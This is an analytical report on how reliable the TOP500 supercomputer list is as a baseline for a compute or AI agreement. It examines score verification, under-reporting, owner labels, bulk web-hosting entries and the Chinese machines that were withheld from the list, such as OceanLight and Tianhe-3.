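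The organisers could easily ask for stronger evidence, such as the solution itself. LineShine's solution is a list of 37.6 million numbers, which would fit in a 301-megabyte file. Testing it means generating the matrix again and performing about 2.8 × 10^15 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the work of finding it (own arithmetic). An ordinary server could do this within a day. A correct solution would show that somebody had solved the equations, but not how fast, because the matrix is known in advance and a slower machine could have spent days on it. To verify the speed as well, an inspector would have to supply fresh random numbers and time the run.

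For now, evidence from outside the benchmark is probably more convincing. A run of this length at 42 megawatts uses about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity (own arithmetic), which the power supplier's records should show. Scientific papers are also hard to fake in quantity, because many research groups would have to invent results consistent with the same hardware. Dongarra describes 14 submissions connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for large scientific computations, that used LineShine. One of the applications he describes, a search for drug candidates, ran on 20,480 nodes, 90 percent of the number in the HPL run. The papers make it very likely that a machine of about this size exists, although they cannot confirm its score to three digits.

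### What the organisers verify

TOP500's call for participation describes three checks. The organisers compare different sources of information. They also draw a random sample from the first 500 systems in their database and ask whoever supplied the information to put them in direct contact with the site. They reserve the right to verify a result independently and to exclude systems that are not valid.

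The organisers intend the sample to give "basic information about the quality of the list in total". It is a much weaker check on any particular machine. They don't state how many systems they sample or what they have found. A random sample of 50 would include LineShine one time in ten, and would miss all ten of the largest machines about a third of the time (own arithmetic). Those ten have half of the list's total speed, so an inspector would check all of them and sample the rest.

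Contacting a machine's owner directly doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. When a manufacturer has supplied the information, it introduces the organisers to its own customer, and both manufacturer and customer benefit from a high score. The conversation could reveal that the manufacturer had listed a machine it never delivered, but it would be less useful if the owner wanted to mislead.

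The TOP500's published rules allow the organisers to verify a score but don't require it, and an entry has no mark to show whether they did. Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, wrote in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) that the claimed speed had needed independent validation and that the list had now provided it, but a place on the list doesn't by itself show that anyone verified the speed.

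LineShine got more attention than most machines because Dongarra wrote a 14-page report on it, but the report describes no measurements of his own. It gives the matrix size as the one "mentioned" for the run and says that the machine "reportedly" ran HPL-MxP. Its comparison table also contains mistakes. It gives LineShine 13,698,720 cores, about 91,000 fewer than the TOP500 list, and El Capitan 5,760 gigabytes of memory, about a thousand times too little for 11,520 nodes with 512 gigabytes each. These mistakes are harmless in an overview for other specialists, but an inspector would have to reconcile the figures.

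Well-documented cases of the organisers disqualifying or withdrawing a score are hard to find, though there may be some in old announcements. False scores may be rare, which is plausible for public laboratories, whose users would notice a machine that was much slower than advertised. Or the organisers may seldom check, or may deal with problems quietly, as their terms allow. Without the results of their sampling, we can't tell which explanation is right.

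Reused scores are easier to spot. A TOP500 page lists four IBM/Lenovo clusters from 2014 at one site, each with 9,168 cores and the same score of 180,119.5 billion operations a second. Separate runs are very unlikely to agree to seven digits, so the submitter almost certainly measured one cluster and used the result for all four. The speeds may well be right, but the score is evidence only that one cluster existed and ran the test. An inventory that counts the other three relies on the submitter's word.

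### Scores that are too low

All the rules on method prevent a machine from looking faster than it is, as one would expect in a competition where owners want to rank highly. They would also help somewhat against a government that inflated its baseline. But they contain nothing to stop a government from hiding capacity by reporting a machine as slower than it is.

The simplest way to understate a machine's performance is to run HPL on only part of it. Owners already do this for ordinary reasons, such as when nodes are broken or set aside for other work. Dongarra's comparison table still gives Fugaku, the Japanese machine now in ninth place, its older score of 415 petaflop/s, which came from 152,064 of its 158,976 nodes. The current entry lists 442 petaflop/s and enough cores to account for all 158,976 nodes. The older result was valid even though the run left out nearly 7,000 nodes.

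El Capitan's entry seems to have a similar gap. The list counts 1,008 cores per node, so the current 11,340,000 cores correspond to 11,250 nodes. Dongarra's report gives the whole machine 11,520 nodes in one place and 11,424 in another. The latest result thus leaves out between 174 and 270 nodes, with four accelerators each (own arithmetic). Rpeak also corresponds to 11,250 nodes, so an inspector who used it to judge the size of the whole installation would underestimate it, as would one who used Rmax.

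LineShine may have 872 more nodes than its HPL run used. Lockwood infers a total of 23,552 from a network diagram. If he is right, the unused nodes have a peak of 105 petaflop/s, and at the same efficiency as the others they would reach about 85 petaflop/s, enough for a place in the top 50 on their own (this report's calculation). The estimate depends on that one diagram and assumes that every frame in it is full. Nobody has to explain the difference, because the list records the speed of the run without requiring the share of the machine used.

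An owner can also run the test badly. Speed depends on the compiler, the settings and whatever else the machine is doing, and a small *n* lowers it because the processors spend more of their time waiting for one another. The published *n* is a partial check, since a matrix much smaller than the memory suggests that the owner made little effort to get a high score. There can be other reasons for a smaller matrix, though. Frontier's takes up about half of the machine's 9.6 petabytes of memory (own arithmetic), probably because the operators kept it in the accelerators' own memory, which is faster.

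An owner does not have to do anything to keep an old score on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that no machine in the top ten improved its performance in the November edition, so all ten scores come from earlier runs. If one of the owners had added a thousand nodes over the summer, the list would not show the upgrade.

A valid HPL result is therefore good evidence that a connected machine could do FP64 arithmetic at no less than the reported rate for one run, which may have been years ago and, in MareNostrum 5's case, lasted about a quarter of an hour. It doesn't establish the machine's maximum speed or whether the owner has another machine. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* names two large Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, that appeared in scientific papers but never on the list.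 Machines can also be missing when nobody wants to hide them. The University of Illinois brought Blue Waters, a Cray machine, into service in 2013 and did not submit it. Data Center Knowledge's *Looking Beyond Linpack* (2013) puts its speed at 11.6 petaflop/s. The project's deputy director, William Kramer, was a public critic of the benchmark. That year's lists therefore omitted one of the largest computers in the United States, even if every score on them was accurate.

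## Deciding which listed machines are scientific

The organisers accept any general-purpose machine that meets their rules, so a correct entry can describe a computer that does little science. In the June 2026 data file from Meuer and colleagues, El Capitan is second, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons. The oil company Eni's HPC7 is sixth, and Microsoft is seventh, the University of Bristol 13th and ExxonMobil 17th. In the table from TOP500, CHIE-4, a commercial AI system owned by the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, is 21st. Portage is 85th, and its manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), uses it to test workloads for itself and its clients, according to News in the Channel's *Now 6 of the Top 10 World's Supercomputers have HPE-built Systems*.

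The hardware doesn't show which of these machines are scientific. El Capitan, HPC7 and Portage are the same HPE model with the same AMD accelerators. Benchmark scores aren't a much better guide. CHIE-4 is eighth on HPCG, a companion test to HPL that depends more on memory and more closely resembles many simulations. On HPCG it narrowly beats the Swiss research machine Alps, which is more than three times as fast on HPL.

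### The sector label

The table adds up the sector labels of the 19 fastest machines in the data file (own arithmetic).

| Label | Machines | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Share of the 19 machines' speed | Share of the whole list's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 11 | 9,157.5 | 77.9% | 48.9% |
| Industry | 4 | 1,774.8 | 15.1% | 9.5% |
| Academic | 2 | 457.7 | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Others | 2 | 358.5 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

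These 19 machines are enough to show that research is the largest sector by speed, because the other 481 together have 47 percent of the total (own arithmetic).

Industry has more machines on the list than any other sector. Jones (2018), in *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List*, counted 284 "Industry" entries, or 57 percent. Statista's *Distribution of the 500 most powerful supercomputers from 2018 to 2021* (2021) gives industry about 53 percent for June 2021. Buntz (2024), in *An overview of the late 2024 supercomputing landscape in 6 charts*, gives it 48.6 percent for November 2024, against 36.5 percent for research. Buntz's shares must be approximate, since 36.5 percent of 500 machines is 182.5. He has no academic category, so it is unclear where he counted university machines.

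The labels are inconsistent. LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy are both European public machines at national computing centres, but LUMI is labelled "Research" and Leonardo is labelled "Academic". Microsoft's Eagle is labelled "Industry", while machines of two other cloud companies, Nebius and Core42, are labelled "Others". Anonymous owners in China also get different labels: "Others" in TOP500's *Internet Service J* and "Industry" in TOP500's *Internet Company (Y)*. Submitters presumably choose the label without much guidance.

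A bigger problem is that the label describes a machine's owner, not its work. Buntz takes "Industry" to mean jobs such as crash simulation and reservoir modelling, but the label covers Eagle as well as Eni's machines. "Research" and "Academic" include public machines for AI, such as Japan's ABCI 3.0 (AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure) and Bristol's Isambard-AI. The field of application on the submission form ought to be more informative, but Jones found that 97 percent of the entries in June 2018 had none. He suggested that the organisers either drop the category or make it compulsory.

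### Web servers entered as supercomputers

In the late 2010s, much of the list consisted of machines that probably did no science. Jones found 283 anonymous entries in the June 2018 list and attributed about 238 of them to cloud, IT-service or web-hosting companies. The other 45 had useful descriptions, and he guessed that "Energy Company (A)" in Italy was Eni. Of the 284 "Industry" entries, only 16 had a named owner that was not a cloud provider.

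Many entries also reused another cluster's score, as with the four IBM/Lenovo clusters from 2014. Jones counted 124 such copies, 56 of them from the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo. Without the copies, the list would have had 376 machines. Lenovo would have dropped from 117 entries to 61, and HPE would have been the largest supplier with 62.

Manufacturers could also divide a large installation into several entries. TOP500's *Internet Company T FF1* describes a Lenovo cluster with 29,920 cores at a site called "Service Provider T". The site had at least two more clusters with the same processor and network, one with 32,000 cores in TOP500's *Lenovo HR650x, Xeon Gold 6133 20C 2.5GHz, 25G Ethernet* and one with 35,200 in another TOP500 page of the same title. The three systems ranked between 274th and 317th in June 2019. Their combined speed is 4.24 petaflop/s (own arithmetic), slightly less than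 that of the machine in 38th place in TOP500's November 2018 list. The entries do not show whether these were separate clusters or parts of one data centre.

The best-informed account of what these machines did came from Mellanox, a network equipment maker with a commercial interest in the question. Its main product, InfiniBand, lost share in the list's statistics whenever somebody entered another batch of Ethernet clusters. Its marketing head, Gilad Shainer, wrote in The Next Platform's *The TOP500 is Dead, Long Live The TOP500* that machines outside high-performance computing made up about 40 percent of the list in 2007, 30 percent in 2015 and more than 45 percent in November 2017. Nineteen of them came from one manufacturer and stood at one Chinese internet company. But Mellanox also sold the Ethernet adapters in these clusters. According to The Next Platform, it knew from its sales that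 only one of the 76 machines using fast Ethernet in June 2018 ran scientific or engineering applications.

Observers without Mellanox's interest came to similar conclusions from the hardware. Lenovo supplied 47 of the 94 machines new to the list in June 2019, according to ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019). Thirty-one of the new entries were Lenovo clusters with the same 2016 processor and a type of Ethernet common in web hosting. ServeTheHome also noted that a machine new to the list in November 2018, at a Chinese internet company, had processors that were already five years old.

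The organisers did not dispute this. In *HPC Under the Covers*, Trader (2018) reports Strohmaier saying that the organisers knew "reasonably well" who used the anonymous machines, but found it harder to establish whether a machine was configured as claimed. By then they required submitters to freeze configurations, because some had split a system into many small entries and later recombined the parts into a larger one to stay on the list. Trader knew of no rule that Lenovo had broken, and found duplicate entries going back to at least 2010, before Lenovo was a significant supplier. She also noted that companies would not take part without anonymity.

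Lenovo's data-centre president said that the company had become the largest TOP500 supplier two years ahead of its 2020 target, according to DataCenterNews. Scott Tease, another Lenovo executive, told WRAL TechWire (2018) that fewer than ten of the listings came from the purchase of IBM's server business and that Lenovo had "organically won and installed" the rest. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can sell and install a cluster and still submit another cluster's score for it.

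Bulk entries distort a count of machines more than a total of computing capacity. In June 2018 Lenovo had 23 percent of the entries but about 12 percent of the total speed, according to The Next Platform. Most of the clusters also had no accelerators, so they would add little AI throughput. An inspector could not exclude every telecoms entry, however, because some did have accelerators, such as a Huawei cluster with Nvidia V100s at an anonymous Chinese "Telecom Company". The rising entry threshold has since pushed the three clusters at Service Provider T off the list. A declaration with a lower threshold would include machines like them, so it would need a rule for whether three similar clusters at one address count as one machine.

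### Three rules applied to four machines

Whether a machine is scientific should depend on how it is used. But for nearly all the listed machines, the public record doesn't show this, so a declaration might have to rely on who owns the machine or what the owner says it is for. The table applies all three rules to El Capitan, HPC7, CHIE-4 and Oak Ridge's Lux.

| Machine | By owner | By declared purpose | By measured use |
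|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Scientific: a government laboratory | Scientific: nuclear weapons simulation | No answer without secret records |
| HPC7 | Not scientific: an oil company | Scientific: engineering computation | Probably scientific |
| CHIE-4 | Not scientific: a telecoms company | Not scientific: commercial AI | Probably not scientific |
| Lux | Scientific: a government laboratory | Both scientific and AI | Depends on what the users run |

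El Capitan is easy to classify by owner or purpose if the drafters accept that designing and maintaining warheads is research and engineering. Measured use would be the most convincing rule for any other machine, but it doesn't work for El Capitan because the United States is unlikely to show foreign inspectors a weapons laboratory's job records. This is a problem because El Capitan has the highest HPL-MxP score of any listed machine and would be valuable for AI.

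*HPC7*, an oil company's machine, is classified differently by owner than by purpose. Oil companies use large computers mainly to turn seismic measurements into images of the rock and to model how oil and gas flow through it. This is engineering computation, but a rule that accepts only public laboratories and universities would exclude it. HPC7's core count corresponds to 3,434 nodes with four accelerators each, or about 13,700 accelerators (own arithmetic). HPC7, Eni's HPC6 and ExxonMobil's Discovery 6 have a combined speed of 1.21 exaflop/s. Classifying machines by declared purpose instead of owner would therefore count as scientific a further tenth of the combined speed of the 19 fastest machines (own arithmetic).

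The three rules probably classify *CHIE-4* the same way, but only as long as SoftBank has no reason to describe it differently. If scientific machines were exempt from a limit, SoftBank could point to the machine's HPCG score and call it a research computer. An inspector would then need to know what SoftBank's staff and customers had been running on it.

*Lux* is hard to classify under every rule. It is at a government laboratory, but it came out of a $1 billion deal between the Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD, and AMD can use about half of its time. The laboratory has opened it to scientists, while Tom's Hardware describes it as built primarily for AI research. The other half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, a government programme instructed to train scientific foundation models, which are large AI models for use across many research problems, and to build AI agents that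 test hypotheses. Training such a model is both scientific research and AI training, so the declared purpose fits both categories.

Measuring use would help with Lux only if the agreement specified which computations count as scientific. If scientific use means simulation and AMD runs none, simulation could be at most half of the total, even if the Genesis Mission ran only simulations. If it means any computation for research, AI training for the Genesis Mission would count, and so might some of AMD's work. An agreement meant to limit AI would have to use the narrower definition, because a training run uses the same chips in the same way whether the model predicts protein shapes or writes advertisements.

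Treating Lux as half a scientific machine and half an AI cluster would not be enough either. Based on figures from The Vanguard USA, AMD's half comes to about 1.75 million node-hours a year. Lux has 500 nodes, so AMD could use the entire machine for 146 days a year without exceeding its share (own arithmetic). A limit on cluster size would therefore have to count all of Lux, although a cap on national capacity could reasonably count half.

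### The evidence each rule would require

Sorting by owner needs the least evidence: a purchase or lease contract and, for a partnership like Lux's, the agreement that divides up the time. People can still get the owner wrong. In November 2025, The Next Platform attributed a new Dell machine to Maximus, a US government contractor. The 2026 data file lists a Dell machine called Maximus-02 under the cloud company Core42, so the journalist probably mistook the machine's name for its owner's. For anonymous entries, only the organisers can identify the owner. Sorting by owner is still useful as a first step, but it would exempt public AI machines and exclude oil companies' simulations.

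Declared purpose is the best rule for an opening declaration. Governments could file it within weeks, and it works for both secret and commercial machines. The operator should have to state what share of the past year's node-hours went to simulation, AI training, running AI models and other work, and who received the time, rather than give a single word such as "Research". For a new machine like Lux, the operator would give planned shares first and actual ones a year later. It would support the declaration with the original tender specification and with allocation reports, which list the projects that received time and how much each one got. Public research centres often publish such reports. Companies would have to prepare them, and would probably want inspectors to keep them confidential.

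Checking the stated shares requires job records. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to nodes, normally logs who ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. Lux supports two schedulers, Slurm, which is common at research centres, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing. An inspector who collected only the Slurm logs could miss much of the machine's AI work. The logs also don't show what a job calculated. A job that ran on 400 nodes for nine days might have been a turbulence simulation or a language model. To tell which, the inspector would need the software and input files, or readings from the chips of how much low-precision arithmetic they did. Operators can alter their own logs, so someone would also have to compare the logs with electricity use.

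Checking job records is too much work for 500 machines, but it might be feasible for the few dozen that have many modern accelerators and claim an exemption. The claim should lapse if the operator refuses to supply the records. Weapons laboratories would need different terms, because they would always refuse. Other governments might accept El Capitan's stated purpose without job records if the exemption covered a fixed number of accelerators that inspectors could count.

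## Finding the Chinese machines that were not submitted

Inspectors can only classify machines they know about, and few Chinese owners still submit theirs to the TOP500. China had 18 systems on the November 2026 list, which put it seventh among countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At its peak, in November 2019, it had nearly 230. At least two of the missing machines would probably be among the ten fastest in the world. Outsiders know about them mainly because the scientists who used them kept publishing papers.

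### When the submissions stopped

Press reports give different dates for when China stopped submitting machines to the TOP500. Jon Peddie Research puts the last LINPACK submission in 2019, and Tom's Hardware puts the stop at about 2021. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* gives 2023. The Express Tribune (2026) implies the same year by calling LineShine China's "first listing in three years". Some accounts also mention 2017, which is when a Chinese machine last led the list before LineShine, not when submissions stopped.

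The number of Chinese systems on the list helps sort out these dates, though it lags behind submissions because old entries take time to drop off. TOP500 ranked a cluster at an anonymous Chinese "Telecom Company" 209th in June 2018, 346th that November and 441st in June 2019, the last edition in which it appeared. A country with many small clusters like this one has to keep submitting new machines to hold its number steady.

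The table gives the organisers' counts. The percentages are own arithmetic.

| Edition | Chinese systems | Change from the edition before |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 173 | |
| June 2022 | 173 | 0% |
| November 2022 | 162 | −6% |
| June 2023 | 134 | −17% |
| November 2023 | 104 | −22% |
| June 2024 | 80 | −23% |
| November 2024 | 63 | −21% |
| June 2025 | 47 | −25% |
| November 2026 | 18 | −27% per edition, on average |

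Kim reported in *South Korea's Latest Supercomputer Already Drops in Ranking* that China had more systems on the list than the United States in November 2021. In June 2022 it still had the most of any country. Its count did not fall between those two editions, even though old clusters were dropping off the bottom of the list, so some Chinese owners were probably still submitting new machines. From 2023 China lost about a fifth to a quarter of its systems in each edition, which is roughly what one would expect if almost no new machines were being submitted.

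The national laboratories stopped entering their largest machines by about 2021. By 2022 China had at least two exascale machines (an exaflop/s or more), and neither had appeared on the list. Companies with racks of ordinary servers stopped in late 2022 or 2023, so the dates given for China's withdrawal mostly describe different groups of owners. A date of 2019 is too early for China as a whole, though it may be right for some manufacturers. ServerNews reports that no new machines with chips from the Chinese processor maker Hygon entered the list between November 2018 and their return in 2026. The United States put Hygon on its export blacklist in June 2019.

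Later reports describe the same lack of disclosure. Asia Economy's *Korea's Supercomputer Performance Steps Back While Others Leap Forward* noted China's reluctance to disclose in May 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted the lack of new Chinese entries in June 2025. In November 2025, Asia Economy's *Jensen Huang's Gift Could Change the Game* called the absence of Chinese supercomputers the list's most unusual feature.

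The drop from nearly 230 systems to 18 overstates the loss of information, because many of the lost entries were web-hosting clusters, which an inventory of scientific machines doesn't need. But in the peak years the list also included systems from some surprisingly sensitive owners. TOP500's *Government (I)* describes a government site in Beijing, in the "Classified" segment, with a 2016 Huawei cluster that ran at 0.48 petaflop/s.

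### The reasons on record

The most direct explanation comes from an unnamed Chinese scientist interviewed in June 2022 for the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The scientist said that reporting to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. By then, Washington had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing, barring American firms from supplying them without a licence. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervises the field, did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions.

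The scientist was involved in the work and knew first-hand that it had halted. The explanation for the halt is less certain, because the article does not say whether the scientist took part in the decision or heard about it from others.

Dongarra receives the LINPACK results, so he knows first-hand what was submitted. He told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that the organisers knew the new machines existed and had read research papers about them, but "nothing has been officially submitted". According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers told him that they were not permitted to submit, and that the aim was to avoid attention from the United States.

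Many press reports attribute the missing submissions to fear of more sanctions, but they usually cite no one who admits to having acted on that fear. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* (2023) gives it as the reason submissions of the fastest machines had stopped. The Next Platform instead describes a boycott, which would be the laboratories' own protest. The researchers' account to Dongarra fits a prohibition better, because people boycotting something don't usually say they lacked permission to take part.

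The evidence for a prohibition is reasonably good, although nobody has published the order or named who gave it. The motive is more of an inference. The government may have wanted to keep the machines out of American headlines and away from the officials who read them. That fits the fact that researchers could still describe the machines in international journals, since a government that wanted to hide their existence would have stopped the papers too.

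### Working out a machine's size from papers

OceanLight, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight, is the easier of the two exascale machines to reconstruct. In 2021 Yong Liu and colleagues won the Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a random quantum circuit on what they called a new Sunway supercomputer. They reported 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 exaflop/s in mixed precision, on 41,932,800 cores.

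According to other papers, the processor, the SW26010-Pro, has 390 cores and a peak of about 14 teraflop/s in FP64 (a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s). Dividing the number of cores in the prize-winning run by 390 gives exactly 107,520 processors. A wrong core count would be unlikely to divide evenly, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same hardware. Together the processors have a peak of 1.5 exaflop/s. The older TaihuLight reached 74 percent of its peak on HPL, according to Dongarra's comparison table. At the same efficiency, OceanLight would score about 1.1 exaflop/s on HPL (own arithmetic).

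Press reports in 2021, citing an unnamed source, gave OceanLight an HPL score of 1.05 exaflop/s, close to the calculated value. But they also gave a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, well below the 1.5 calculated from the papers. The leaked run may have used only part of the machine or a lower clock speed. With either the reported or the calculated HPL score, OceanLight would be fourth on the current list, just ahead of Aurora.

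Researchers have also used OceanLight for AI. In 2022 a Chinese team described training a very large model on 37 million of its cores, at about one exaflop/s in mixed precision. A limit on AI training would therefore have to cover OceanLight, even though its owners built it for scientific work.

Much less is certain about Tianhe-3, which China's National University of Defense Technology built. It also appeared in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, according to Tom's Hardware. Its designers have published a description of its MT-3000 processor, which has a peak of 11.6 teraflop/s in FP64, but the number of processors is uncertain. A peak of one exaflop/s would take about 86,000 of them (own arithmetic). Press estimates of the HPL speed range from about 1 to 1.6 exaflop/s.

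Even the number of missing machines is unclear. The South China Morning Post wrote in 2022 that China had completed "prototypes" of three exascale computers: the new Sunway, Tianhe-3 and one from the manufacturer Sugon. A prototype can be a few racks for testing a design or the first full-size machine. The Sunway has 42 million cores, too many to fit in a few racks. The Sugon machine appears much less often in the scientific literature and may never have reached full size. The 2019 blacklisting also covered Sugon.

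#### A check on the method

LineShine is a rare chance to test such estimates, because information about it was published before it had a score. Jon Peddie Research reported on it in May 2026, and for details of its software Lockwood cites an April 2026 paper on training models of the forces between atoms. The search for drug candidates described in Dongarra's report used 20,480 nodes, each with a peak of 120.6 teraflop/s.

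Someone with only these figures would have calculated a peak of 2.47 exaflop/s. Assuming TaihuLight's efficiency of 74 percent, they would have predicted an HPL score of 1.83 exaflop/s, 17 percent below the actual score. With LineShine's actual efficiency of 80 percent, the estimate would still have been 10 percent too low (own arithmetic). Such errors arise because scientists rarely get every node of a machine for one job, and because outsiders have to guess the efficiency.

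That is a decent result for a method that needs no cooperation from the owner. One success doesn't establish the method's usual error, and LineShine's designers published unusually complete hardware data. But it suggests that a large run reported in a paper gives a useful minimum for the size of a machine, perhaps 10 to 20 percent below the true size. The compilers of an inventory could enter that minimum and ask the owner to correct it.

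The method depends on the machine having academic users, so one that only weapons designers use might never appear in a paper. Papers also seldom give a street address, and they can't show whether an institute has a second copy of the same machine. A paper from 2021 is decent evidence that OceanLight existed that year, but weaker evidence that it is still running, because five years is a long time in the life of a supercomputer.

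### China's own list

The TOP100, a national ranking published by Chinese supercomputing organisations, includes only some of the Chinese machines missing from the TOP500. Tom's Hardware found in 2023 that many machines on the TOP100 were not on the TOP500, but that none of them had reached an exaflop/s. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were therefore absent from the TOP100, at least at full size.

They were still absent in 2025. Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, reports that LineShine leads the 2026 edition and is 4.5 times as fast as the previous year's leader, which must therefore have had about 488 petaflop/s (own arithmetic). The 2023 leader had 487.94 petaflop/s, so it was almost certainly the same machine. It would be eighth on the current TOP500, between Microsoft's Eagle and Eni's HPC6, but that list has no machine like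 it.

The 2023 edition gave its leader 15,974,400 cores, which is exactly 40,960 processors with 390 cores each (own arithmetic). OceanLight's processor has 390 cores, and TaihuLight has 40,960 nodes, so somebody may have rebuilt TaihuLight with the newer chips. If so, the TOP500 is still listing the old machine, at 93 petaflop/s, in place of one five times as fast, and an inventory would need another entry. Alternatively, the owners of OceanLight may have run HPL on 38 percent of it, in which case a separate entry would count the same processors twice.

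The national list is a useful supplement for finding mid-sized machines. It doesn't help with the largest ones, probably because it is also public and American officials can read it.

### LineShine in June 2026

The TOP500 organisers announced LineShine on 23 June 2026 as a "previously unlisted system". World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reprints a press report from the same day on why the designers submitted it. Dongarra, who had recently inspected the machine in Shenzhen, was told while in China that it had been built without government funding and that the designers therefore felt they were permitted to enter it.

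Dongarra's technical report mentions neither the visit nor the funding. Dongarra described the visit first-hand, and it is not in doubt. The statement about the funding passed from an unnamed person in China to Dongarra and then to a journalist, and no published accounts support it.

Other facts about the machine are hard to reconcile with the statement. LineShine is at a national supercomputing centre. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) says that the machine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs both that centre and the one in Guangzhou. The university, which is public, also claims in the title to have led the project. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) describes the machine as a second phase, presumably of the national centre. Perhaps the designers meant that a city-owned company or private investors paid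 for it, and that no money came from the central government's research programmes.

Even if the statement is only loosely true, it implies that the designers knew of a rule, or at least an expectation, that government-funded machines stay off the list. Such a rule would cover both OceanLight and Tianhe-3, so LineShine's appearance on the list is no reason to expect theirs.

#### What the designers left out

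The designers published a lot about LineShine, including the number of cores in each processor, the memory, the cabinet layout and the network design, but they did not disclose who made the chips. Dongarra's report says the exact processor model, the manufacturer and the fabrication process are "not stated".

The Next Web mentions reports that link the chip to Huawei, and Lockwood lists a Huawei mathematics library and Huawei communication software among the programs on the machine. The software is weaker evidence than it may appear, since a centre could choose it for another company's processor. It also does not show which factory made the chips.

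This omission matters little for a ranking, but it would matter much more for an agreement that limited chips, because inspectors could compare the number of processors in a machine with the output of the factory that supplied them. LineShine has more than 45,000 processors. If the factory made 60,000, about 15,000 are somewhere else, and an inspector who doesn't know which factory made them can't look for the rest.

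The machine's size is also slightly uncertain. The HPL run used 45,360 processors. Dongarra's report gives more than 90 cabinets with 256 two-processor nodes each, and 90 full cabinets would hold 46,080 processors. The Institute of Physics Belgrade gives 92 cabinets and around 47,000 processors. Lockwood's estimate from the network diagram agrees with this, working out at 47,104 processors (own arithmetic). However, both figures may come from the same presentation by Lu Yutong.

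The lowest and highest figures differ by less than 4 percent, which is too little to conceal a second system the size of LineShine. Planned expansion is a larger problem for anyone setting a baseline. According to Lockwood, the network could connect up to 100,000 nodes, more than four times the present number. The full design has 36 network cabinets, of which 32 were in place at the launch. A baseline would have to record the processors present on a stated date, because later additions could otherwise pass as part of the original plan.

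### The November entry from China Telecom

A second machine of interest, CTyun HPC, appeared in November 2026. ServerNews describes it as a cloud platform of the state-owned operator China Telecom, with Hygon C86 7493 processors and C588 accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX. It is a better sign of openness than LineShine in one respect, because its entry names the makers of both chips, including Hygon, which has been on the American blacklist for seven years.

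It is also closer to what an agreement on AI would cover, because it has accelerators and belongs to a company that sells computing to others. But China Telecom has other machines. An earlier article in Tom's Hardware describes the company's Central Intelligent Computing Center, which contains only Chinese parts and can reportedly train AI models with trillions of parameters. The article gives a figure of five exaflop/s without stating the number format, and the figure seems to cover all of China Telecom's machines together. The TOP500 entry therefore covers only part of the company's computing capacity, and it doesn't show how large that part is.

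The organisers wrote of the November edition that, apart from LineShine, "no other big system from China was reported" (TOP500, 2026), but they did not define "big". The fastest new machine in that edition was a South Korean one with 342.6 petaflop/s, so CTyun HPC must be slower.

### Renewed openness or a chosen exception

These two entries could be the start of a return to the list. LineShine's designers let a foreign expert inspect it. Lu presented the network at the organisers' session in Hamburg, and research groups entered their work on the machine for the Gordon Bell Prize. CTyun HPC followed at the next opportunity. Institutions that had been silent for years might well begin with one or two machines, see how other countries react and then submit more.

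If China is becoming more open about its supercomputers again, the older machines should also appear on the list. They would be easy to submit, since Chinese laboratories run HPL on new systems anyway and OceanLight and Tianhe-3 probably already have scores. November 2026 was the first edition in which they could have followed LineShine, and neither appeared. One edition isn't much evidence, because a government might take longer than five months to change a rule. If they are still missing after three or four more editions, the case for renewed openness will be weak.

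The pattern so far fits a selective return better. Tom's Hardware points out that LineShine contains no Western parts for Washington to cut off, and that the reported lack of public funding makes it politically safer to disclose. Disclosure also put little at risk for the Shenzhen centre, which the United States had already blacklisted in April 2021. The designers withheld only the identity of the chip maker, which might still lead to penalties for the factory or its equipment suppliers. The publicity was also valuable. The Express Tribune quotes experts who took the result as a demonstration of Chinese self-sufficiency, and Addison Snell, an analyst at Intersect360 Research, said he was surprised only that the designers had wanted the recognition.

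The American reaction to LineShine shows why Chinese laboratories with other unlisted machines might hesitate to submit them. In the report that announced LineShine's first place, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation called for tighter controls on the export and manufacture of general-purpose processors for China, describing their present treatment as "a loophole in the current regulations". LineShine's designers had shown that a machine without accelerators could rank first in the world, and the first policy proposal to follow would make such machines harder to build.

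Penalties may not fully explain the long gap in Chinese submissions. Many companies were on the 2019 list because manufacturers wanted to rank high in the sales statistics, and that motive could have faded without any pressure from Washington. After October 2022, American export controls also made it harder for Chinese firms to buy the newest accelerators, so some may have had fewer machines worth submitting. Neither reason explains the absence of OceanLight or Tianhe-3, which used Chinese chips and would have brought their owners great prestige.

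For anyone using the TOP500 as a baseline, selective reporting is in some ways worse than none. When a country has no large machines on the list, users can see that something is missing, but with LineShine in first place, China's entry looks complete. If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still running, their combined speed is between 2.1 and 2.7 exaflop/s, about the same as LineShine's. The TOP500 would then show only about half the combined speed of China's three largest known scientific machines (own arithmetic).

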